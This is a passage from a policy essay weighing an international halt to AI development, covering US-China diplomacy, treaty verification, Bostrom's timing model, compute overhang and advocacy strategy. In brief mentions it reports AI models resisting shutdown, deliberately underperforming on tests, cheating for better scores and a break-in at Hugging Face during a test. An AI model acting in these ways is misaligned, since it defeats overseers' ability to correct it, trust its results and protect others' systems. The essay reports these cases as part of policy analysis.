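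Governments can get rival companies to coordinate to some extent. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, and announced dates for hiring outside auditors and setting minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It announced no date for halting any AI development.

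### What China has said

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated in October) collects statements suggesting that China might agree to a halt, though Americans who oppose one often assume it never would. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Yi Zeng, a leading figure in China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

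MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they aren't a balanced sample. Even so, no Chinese official in the memo proposes to stop AI development. The ambassador's remark comes closest, but it describes an off switch. A country that is behind also has a reason to call for common rules, whatever it thinks of the danger, because they might slow the leader.

The most persuasive evidence is probably a September 2026 document from the committee that sets China's AI safety standards. It warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself and might develop faster than people can anticipate or control. It also discusses reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests. Chinese companies are among the main readers of such standards, so the committee had less reason to write for foreign governments.

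Independent specialists see real but limited change. China created its AI safety institute in 2025 after years of work by a small group of scientists and policy experts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that safety had become a possible priority in China, though secondary to faster economic growth. Tech Policy Press reports that Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, thinks China now takes AI risks more seriously, but it also cites a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Singer (2026), another Carnegie researcher, wrote before the May summit in Beijing that there would never be a good time for US-China AI diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

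The Fudan analysis of Anthropic's proposal gives a less welcoming Chinese view. It notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public three days before publishing the proposal, and suggests that talk of danger helps the company attract investors and protect its position. It also casts doubt on whether anyone could verify a pause, since companies can train models inside private data centres and thousands of smaller groups develop AI too. It adds that in May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, where outsiders can't see what happens.

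Some of this is too pessimistic, because few of the thousands of groups developing AI have enough chips to train a frontier model. The suspicion of American motives matters more for the two-country example. If Chinese analysts think an American call for a pause is a way to keep an American lead, it gives them no reason to believe that Americans consider the risk high or would really stop.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

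The American and Chinese governments first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans mostly raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese mostly objected to American restrictions on their industry. Some Americans complained that China had sent diplomats and general policy officials who didn't engage with the risks of frontier AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

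China and the United States resumed talks on AI in 2026. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After Xi met President Trump in Washington that week, the two countries announced a channel for handling AI incidents and what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

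The incident channel is a modest measure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely use would be to report an AI agent that had entered the other country's computers without permission. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

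By early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. Russian state media outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

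Trump's position was less clear. At the summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. At a briefing in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

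These remarks are consistent if Trump would accept a deal between two leaders but not an international authority. AI Safety in China noted that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September while offering to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). MIRI's draft would suit Trump better on this point because it starts with a two-member council.

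The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the summit includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major action. Each side probably wants to keep control of its own weapons anyway, so the promise doesn't show that either would give up something it values.

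In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the summit, his government had tightened the rules that keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and China objected. So the American official in charge of the dialogue also wants to win the race. Countries often negotiate and compete at once, but nothing either government has announced so far would limit training.

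Even with more political will, the talks could move slowly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government yet has institutions that can test models and also have authority over national security. A halt would need both, and a way to discuss secrets with a rival. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

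### Two treaties, one with inspections

Anthropic's June proposal cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as a reason to think rivals could verify a pause. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987, when their countries trusted each other very little. It banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Within four years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each had posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

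The treaty lasted three decades, long enough for many of the plans that supporters of a halt have in mind. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Russia denied the accusation. Inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went wrong much sooner. It bans biological weapons completely but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. By cheating, the Soviet Union gained a large arsenal of weapons that other countries had given up.

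Inspectors can find and count large clusters of chips, much as they can missiles. Better algorithms are harder to detect because, like germs, they can be developed in a small laboratory without anyone noticing. An agreement that relied on chip counts alone would therefore be verifiable at first, like the INF Treaty, but as algorithms improved it would become hard to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention.

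Another difficulty, according to the Fudan analysis, is that AI companies now update their models every few months or even weeks, while missiles hardly change during negotiations. The INF talks began in 1981 and took six years. A limit on computing power would help because it doesn't have to name particular models, but AI could still change a great deal during talks that long.

A treaty can also fail to cover a technology that later becomes important. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled that the Treaty of Versailles restricted German air power after the First World War but didn't mention rockets, and German engineers became the best in the world at building them. The same reader worried that China could use phones to train AI without technically running a data centre. Others thought this would fail because phones exchange data far too slowly. Loopholes are still a reasonable worry, especially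 if someone finds a new way to build AI that falls outside the treaty's definition of training.

### If a country refuses

If the United States and China both joined an agreement, they could probably hold back most other countries by refusing to sell them chips. It would be harder to hold back China if it refused to join. The United States already restricts which chips China can buy, and on 20 November Trump said he could accept selling it none. But he added that China makes its own chips and would make more if the United States stopped selling. Bessent said China was ordering few of the best chips it was allowed to buy while it built up its own industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. Withholding chips is therefore a strong threat now, but it will weaken if China catches up.

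If the United States refused, China would have even less to threaten it with. China could restrict exports of other materials, but American companies design most of the world's AI chips.

That leaves sabotage and force, which MIRI's draft would allow as a last resort. Against a small country, an attack on a data centre might succeed without starting a wider conflict. A nuclear power could retaliate, and its leaders might think the superintelligence threat was an excuse to keep their country weak.

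Suppose that in the two-country example one country has stopped, its rival is racing, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, so that waiting is worth −20. If an attack would either restore the mutual stop, worth 6, or lead to a nuclear war, worth −100, then attacking is better than waiting as long as the chance of war is below about 25 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk of AI catastrophe, the limit is still almost 7 per cent. Real attacks are much less certain to work, which lowers these limits. But leaders who are convinced of the danger could still persuade themselves to risk a nuclear war, and they might be wrong about what their rival is doing. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

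Escalation is also possible without a halt, because a government that expects its rival to soon gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack. Under an agreement, both sides would at least know in advance what might provoke an attack, and a suspected country would have a way to prove its innocence. In September the US and Chinese governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and that work would help with or without a halt.

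## What would a halt cost, and could it make the outcome worse?

If the United States and China agreed to stop and kept their word, people would go without the benefits of more advanced AI. Many supporters of a halt, including MIRI, expect a safe superintelligence to be enormously useful. A halt could also make the world less safe, for example by making progress more sudden once development resumed or by driving development into secret military projects. Some of these harms count against every halt and others only against a badly designed or very short one, though critics often list them together.

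### Deaths during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, about 15 per cent of the people now alive would die because of a 20-year halt, while extinction would kill all of them. On this simple calculation, the halt is worthwhile for them only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 15 percentage points.

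The figure falls if the halt is shorter or AI would have prevented fewer deaths:

| Length of halt | AI would prevent every death | Half of deaths | A tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 years | 3.75 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 years | 15 points | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |

The figures in the first column are probably far too high for the early years, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. MIRI's draft treaty would still allow AI for drug discovery, so a halt on those terms would prevent only the additional benefits that more general AI could bring.

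The calculation also overstates the harm of a halt when the risk is high, because many of the people who died during the halt would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the risk without a halt is 50 per cent, on average half of the people now alive survive. With a 20-year halt, 85 per cent live to see advanced AI, so the same number survive if the halt lowers the risk to 41 per cent, a cut of nine points. If the risk starts at 90 per cent, a cut of only two points is enough, but if it starts at 20 per cent, the halt has to bring it below 6 per cent. If it starts below 15 per cent, even removing it entirely wouldn't make up for the deaths during the halt.

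Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. A person who gives those generations as much total weight as everyone now alive should accept a 20-year halt if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 7.5 percentage points, rather than 15. For a person who gives them nine times as much weight, 1.5 points should be enough. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk by one point. Few people would accept so long a delay, but most care about more than their own generation.

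But caring more about future generations doesn't make every harm from delay matter less. Advanced AI might protect humanity from other extinction threats, such as engineered pandemics. If those threats carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and AI would have removed them, a 20-year halt would have to reduce the risk from AI by about two additional percentage points to compensate, however much someone cares about the future.

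Lost income probably matters less than lost lives. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. A halt that cost 5 per cent of national income every year for 20 years would cost one year's income in total, and would be justified if it reduced extinction risk by about one percentage point. The loss would be much larger if AI would otherwise have made people many times richer, though extra money does less for people who are already rich.

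No design can avoid the cost of delay entirely. It counts against every halt, and it grows with the halt's length.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom asks what people should do if they care only about those now alive. In his simplest example, they have to build superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that people of all ages would die as rarely as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Under these assumptions, building it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

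People can also wait while alignment research reduces the risk. In the next version of the model, another year is worthwhile as long as it takes more points off the risk than the share of people who would die that year and would otherwise have survived the launch. The best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which it falls, m is the present yearly death rate and n is the death rate after a success.

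Bostrom sets m at 2.5 per cent because a constant death rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is now less than a third of that, and it will rise only gradually as the people now alive get older. This makes a large difference to the answer, as the table shows for a case where research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. The middle column comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column uses the same formula with the present death rate.

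| Risk at the start | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 25 years |

Whenever waiting makes sense in the model, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk of extinction has fallen to 19 per cent at the higher death rate, or 6 per cent at the lower one. The right answer for people now alive is somewhere between the two columns. So even someone who gives future generations no weight could support a halt of 10 to 20 years, if they thought the initial risk was 50 per cent and that research would make steady progress.

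If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before it, the 9.4-year figure rises to 11.3 years. If life after a success would also be twice as good, it falls to 6.7. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

Readers objected most to the moral assumption. One commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting life-years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the assumption all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out. Another reader pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as a few people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would favour a longer wait if waiting made them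 less likely.

A third suggestion was to work on ageing directly. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence. Governments could therefore reduce the harm from a halt by spending more on longevity research during it.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper accelerationist and its position abhorrent. Bostrom does want developers to reach AGI quickly, but he wants them to be ready to pause before they release it widely. He also says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

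### What happens when the halt ends?

During a halt to training, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When the halt ends, developers can use all the new chips and algorithms at once, and AI may suddenly become much more capable. Researchers call this stored-up potential compute overhang.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argues that AI capabilities could jump suddenly when a pause ends, because developers could then use the better hardware built in the meantime. She considers this one of the main reasons to oppose a pause. The computing power that a given sum buys had doubled about every 2.5 years, so she expected it to grow 16-fold in 10 years and 256-fold in 20. She also thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps, because with gradual progress developers can use each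 well-tested model to help align the next.

The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, as in the earlier example of a cap on compute, this is what developers would gain at the end of a five-year halt:

| What continues during the halt | Gain in effective compute at the end | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research at the old pace | About 760,000 times | 5 years |
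| Research at the old pace, with better chips but no extra spending | About 970 times | 2.5 years |
| Research at the old pace, with no new chips | 243 times | 2 years |
| Research at a tenth of the old pace, with no new chips | 1.7 times | About 10 weeks |

Even in the first row, AI would only catch up with where it would have been without a halt. But developers would make five years of progress in one step, without the intermediate models in which they might have seen what goes wrong.

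Belrose noted that neither the 2023 open letter nor PauseAI's proposal at the time covered hardware research. MIRI's draft does cover it, but lets monitored factories keep making existing designs, so the number of chips could still grow a lot. Governments could also limit production, or raise the permitted size of training runs in small steps after the halt. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, especially if countries outside the agreement were catching up.

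Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a long pause on training alone, but a weak one to a halt that also covers chips and research and ends gradually. A six-month pause would cause at most a fourfold jump, but it would also give researchers little time.

### Would safety research suffer?

Belrose also expects a pause to make alignment research worse, because researchers need to test their methods on real models. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study and produced mostly theory, including MIRI's failed programme.

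Researchers would be much better equipped in a halt that started now than in the one Belrose worried about, which would have confined them to GPT-4. She thought GPT-4 could hardly be better aligned than it already was. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in are far more capable and plainly not well aligned, so researchers would still have plenty to study without building anything stronger. Belrose also argued that training would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because such plans don't help a model get better feedback. That argument doesn't cover bad behaviour that earns a better score, such as the cheating by OpenAI's models.

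During a halt, researchers couldn't test their methods on more capable models. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built AGI but before they release it, when they can study the system and use it to help with the research. He recommends developing AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it.

It would be hard for developers to stop at the right moment, with competitors probably only months behind. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could then suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. His plan also assumes that a system is safe to study before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a more capable system might do harm before release.

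People go without stronger models during any halt, and they lose the most if it starts early and lasts a long time. Bostrom warns that if a short pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

### Secret and military projects

Belrose expects that if only some countries stopped, illegal laboratories would appear in them and train models on chips abroad. The least cautious researchers would move to employers in other countries or work for them remotely. Bostrom worries that exemptions for national security could shift AI development from companies to armed forces. The public would then know less about it, more of the work would go toward destructive uses, and a small group might find it easier to seize power.

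Both problems are worst when a halt leaves out some countries or exempts their armies. In this part of her essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose assumed that the pause would not be international, because she thought a worldwide agreement highly unlikely. One reader saw a national pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were ready. Belrose replied in the comments that calling it a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that a global pause will follow, and that people should ask what happens if none does. Another reader disagreed with Belrose that supporters of a pause have the burden of proof, arguing that any significant risk of catastrophe already meets most of that burden and that the main question is whether other countries would join.

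A worldwide halt without exemptions would remove most of the reason to move abroad, but somebody might still build superintelligence in secret. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe without a halt is 50 per cent. A secret project that succeeds might carry a risk of 80 per cent, because its staff would be less careful and nobody outside could warn them. Patient development after a halt might carry a risk of 20 per cent. With these invented numbers, the halt lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a secret success is below one half. But if patient development were no safer than development today, a halt would raise the overall risk if there were any chance of a secret success.

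Secret development is therefore a reason to design a halt carefully and keep it no longer than necessary. But a project small enough to hide would probably be slow, so secret development would usually make the outcome worse only if the halt achieved little else.

### Who would hold the power?

Belrose would oppose even a global pause that worked. She thinks enforcing one would require a global government, and that such a government would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

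For the first few years, governments would mainly have to watch large data centres and a few chip factories. But the price of computing has halved every two or three years, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. One estimate based on the human brain suggests that people could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft sets its training limit at that level. If the estimate is right, the limit would have to fall, and governments would have to watch many more people.

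Supporters can reply that voters and governments would almost certainly abandon the halt before accepting a police state. That is plausible for democracies, but surveillance can also grow in small steps, so nobody may have to choose openly between the two. A race to superintelligence might concentrate power even more than a halt would.

MIRI's draft leaves most of the power to investigate people with national governments and doesn't set up a world government. Power might become most concentrated when the halt ends. If the single international project that the drafters suggest then built a controllable superintelligence, whoever directed the project would have no competitor.

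This danger grows with time, so it is a serious objection to a halt of several decades but hardly applies to a pause of a year or two that relies on inspecting the largest data centres.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Some moratoriums have ended quickly, while others have lasted. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and resumed them under new rules soon afterwards. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power. This became part of a complete phase-out, which Germany finished in 2023. Bans on human cloning also remain in place, with no expected end date.

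AI could easily follow the German example. Nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, so a government that demands proof might wait for decades. The longer the halt lasts, the more overhang there may be, which would give governments another reason not to end it. Bostrom adds that the people in charge will seldom be very old or very sick, so they and their successors can expect to benefit from waiting a little longer.

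Even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent adds a lot to the expected loss for people now alive. If AI would prevent every death and a 20-year halt has a 10 per cent chance of never ending, the simple break-even rises from 15 to 23.5 percentage points. For future generations, the loss from a permanent halt depends on how much better their lives would be with superintelligence, since they would still exist without it. Someone who thinks humanity can flourish without superintelligence might not consider a permanent halt a loss at all.

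The risk is greatest for an open-ended halt, though the German case shows that a short pause can become open-ended. An expiry date would help, but it might end the halt before anyone had solved alignment. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, but the United States or China could withdraw, so the halt would last forever only if both governments kept preferring it to the consequences of leaving.

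## Should advocates ask for the full halt or for smaller steps?

Advocates who want a halt despite these drawbacks can demand it outright, though neither the American nor the Chinese government supports one. Or they can ask for something legislators might pass soon, such as safety tests or incident reports, and hope that this reduces the risk or makes later steps easier. Much of the disagreement concerns the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without seeming extreme. A halt was well outside it in 2024, when several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, save its credibility for later and propose only policies within the window.

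### Asking for the full halt

MIRI gave three reasons for rejecting this advice. Many other organisations were already compromising, and MIRI said that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but softened the message in public, so there was room for a group that said exactly what it thought. MIRI also believed that audiences had grown numb to ordinary political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it thought a halt was so drastic that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" would move governments to adopt one, so it wanted to break the limits of acceptable policy debate rather than shift them.

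The gap is much smaller than in 2024, because PauseAI, ControlAI and some members of the US Congress and the British Parliament now openly call for a halt or a ban on superintelligence. One more blunt organisation therefore adds less. MIRI offered no evidence about what audiences can tell, and a warning of extinction may also sound manipulative to someone who doesn't believe it. The third reason is harder to dismiss. MIRI's draft treaty requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, and they probably won't agree unless they think the danger is enormous. But even if a halt requires the full message, that message could still be very unlikely to produce one.

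MIRI accepted that its candour would lead some people to discount its views or stop inviting it for a while, but hoped that its reputation for honesty would matter more in the long run. It also thought it useful to have a proposal under discussion, even an unpopular one.

PauseAI also makes one large demand, but mainly because it is trying to organise voters. PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes say Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Politicians notice such support most easily when many people want the same thing. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the social movement researcher Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress political leaders when their members seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. They also think voters who organise around a pause would help pass any serious safety law, even if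 no pause followed.

This is a good argument for having one demand, but the demand doesn't have to be a halt. ControlAI's ban on superintelligence is just as simple, and a movement could also rally behind an off switch. The choice may hardly matter for individual supporters. A congressional assistant who receives one letter asking for a halt and another asking for preparations to halt later will probably record both as support for AI regulation.

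Da Rui and Fournes add that people who believe a pause is impossible help make it impossible, because they don't try. Their argument holds in the earlier two-country example when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, because each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. At a 1 per cent risk, both countries race regardless of what they expect the other to do, so more optimism about a pause wouldn't help.

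### Staying within the window

Groups that ask for smaller steps hope to gain access to officials, allies from outside the field, and laws that can pass. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes what advocates achieved by working quietly inside institutions. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, the UK set up its AI Security Institute, and the European Union included safety testing and transparency rules in its AI Act. But President Trump cancelled the order, and the EU has since delayed parts of its act. Laws that few voters asked for are easy to undo, so the value of a small law depends partly on how long it will last.

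The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* shows how a smaller demand can attract allies. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, launched it with two partner organisations at the United Nations in September 2025. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do, or that people must never do with them. The organisers suggested examples, such as AI copying itself without permission or controlling the launch of nuclear weapons, but didn't insist on any. They left out the word "extinction" because they thought most heads of state and organisations would otherwise refuse to sign. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

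A month later, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a prohibition of superintelligence. Its statement had over 50,000 signatures by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. So a bold demand can still attract a large coalition, though perhaps one made up of different people. But signing either text required very little of the signers, and they may still disagree about an actual law.

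The red lines also show that a modest demand can be harder to define than a large one. When a reader asked why the examples did not mention superintelligence, an organiser replied that a line against AI improving itself would cover the step before superintelligence. The reader pointed out that AI companies already use AI for much of their research, and that having a person approve each of the AI's decisions might not slow the research much. Officials would have to decide how much automation was too much, whereas they could define a ban on large training runs just by setting a size limit.

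Some people who work on AI safety fear that a popular movement for a halt would backfire. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects people with simplistic views to take it over, push unworkable proposals and make more reasonable organisations look bad by association. Others worry about polarisation. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, says his organisation absolutely must avoid what happened to climate change, which divided American voters by party. Support from both parties matters especially for a halt, because a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate and so, in practice, votes from both Democrats and Republicans.

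Asking for less may not prevent a backlash, though. A network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't. It presumably opposes even some candidates who want only modest rules.

So far, there is also little sign that a failed demand discredits everyone who worries about AI. No company followed the 2023 letter's call for a six-month pause, yet two months later the heads of leading companies signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. Campaigners probably risk more credibility when they tie a demand to a prediction. For example, companies have sold models well above PauseAI's GPT-4 limit without the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A politician who remembers this may take the next proposed limit less seriously.

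### Is a slower, supervised race easier to get?

Some people want governments to intervene drastically but would rather not stop AI development. They favour a controlled takeoff, in which governments put most advanced chips under shared supervision and then let frontier research continue slowly and carefully, with AI systems doing much of the alignment work. Christiano's preference for slowing down now, and slowing down much more later, is somewhat similar.

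In 2025 one supporter of a halt doubted that a controlled takeoff would be any easier to achieve. Both plans start by moving chips to places that inspectors can monitor. Governments would do this only if they already took the danger very seriously, and by then they might be willing to consider a halt as well. A halt is also an obvious point for countries to agree on, because everyone just stops. In a controlled takeoff, officials would have to keep distinguishing safer training runs from more dangerous ones while companies lobbied them. The supporter also thought either plan could remove companies' commercial reason to rush, as long as a trusted third party decided which training runs could go ahead.

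Defenders of a controlled takeoff reasonably reply that an election or a shift in power could end a halt before researchers had solved alignment, and the world might then rush through the dangerous period it had been trying to avoid. A controlled takeoff slows down that whole period. Experts also disagree about how hard alignment is, so leaders may find it easier to agree to go slowly than to stop. The two plans can be combined, with a short halt to prepare and a controlled takeoff afterwards.

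A halt would be only partly simpler than smaller steps. "Stop" is a simple slogan, and officials would make far fewer decisions about new models during a halt, but they would still need some of the same judgement. MIRI's own draft distinguishes permitted, controlled and prohibited research, makes exceptions for medical AI, and leaves somebody to decide when it is safe to continue.

### An example with numbers

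Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. On average, the campaign reduces the risk by 1 point (2 per cent of 50). A campaign for a smaller law has a 30 per cent chance of success and the law would cut the risk by 3 points, so it reduces the risk by 0.9 points on average. The halt campaign comes out slightly ahead, but one different guess is enough to change the result in either direction:

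| What changes | Campaign for a halt | Campaign for a smaller law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The halt has a 1% chance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The halt has a 4% chance | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| The total risk is only 20%, so a halt cuts it by at most 20 points | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A long halt costs as many lives as a 15-point risk of extinction | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Half of all small laws don't last | 1.0 | 0.45 |
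| The halt campaign makes another group's small law 10 points more likely | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| The halt campaign makes another group's small law 10 points less likely | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Passing the small law makes a later halt 2 points more likely | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Passing the small law makes a later halt 2 points less likely | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The campaign is worth four times as much if the chance of a worldwide halt is 4 per cent rather than 1 per cent, but nobody can tell those chances apart. Someone who accepts MIRI's premise that nothing less than a halt will prevent extinction should replace the 3 points with roughly zero. A small law would then be useful only if it made a halt more likely. Much of the disagreement about strategy is therefore about how large the risk is and what would reduce it.

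The last four rows show how one campaign can affect another. Demanding a halt loses its advantage if it lowers the chance of someone else's small law by just over three percentage points. A small law could make a halt more likely, by giving officials practice in checking what companies do, but it could also make one less likely. Some supporters of a halt complain that companies' voluntary safety policies have made one less likely, because other people present those policies as the sensible middle ground and a halt as the extreme.

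### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Researchers who study protest have tested whether a movement's radical members change support for its moderates. The radicals can raise that support by making the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or lower it by giving the whole movement a bad name. Either change is called a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate change with 1,656 participants. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company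 property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

| First group's demand | First group's tactics | Support for the moderate animal group (1 to 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
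| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments. The effect was small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from those who had read about radical tactics and another from those who hadn't, the first would support the moderate group more about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if tactics made no difference. Radical demands had no statistically reliable effect on that support.

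This weakens the hope that MIRI's demand will make smaller ones look moderate, because MIRI combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics. Support is slightly higher in the second row of the table than in the first, but the difference could easily be chance. The radical group itself lost support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for it fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it had a radical demand and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics, so the demand reduced support more. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and a colleague, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause.

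The experiments may also overstate the benefit to moderates. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which strengthens the contrast. In real politics, people may hear about the groups weeks apart, and opponents will try to persuade them that the groups are the same.

Evidence from newspapers suggests that the effect is brief and depends on the reader. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about climate protests. When the press had recently written more about Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Comments also became more favourable on left-leaning news sites, but they became more hostile on right-leaning ones.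 None of the benefits lasted. This pattern is a concern for a cause that needs support from both parties.

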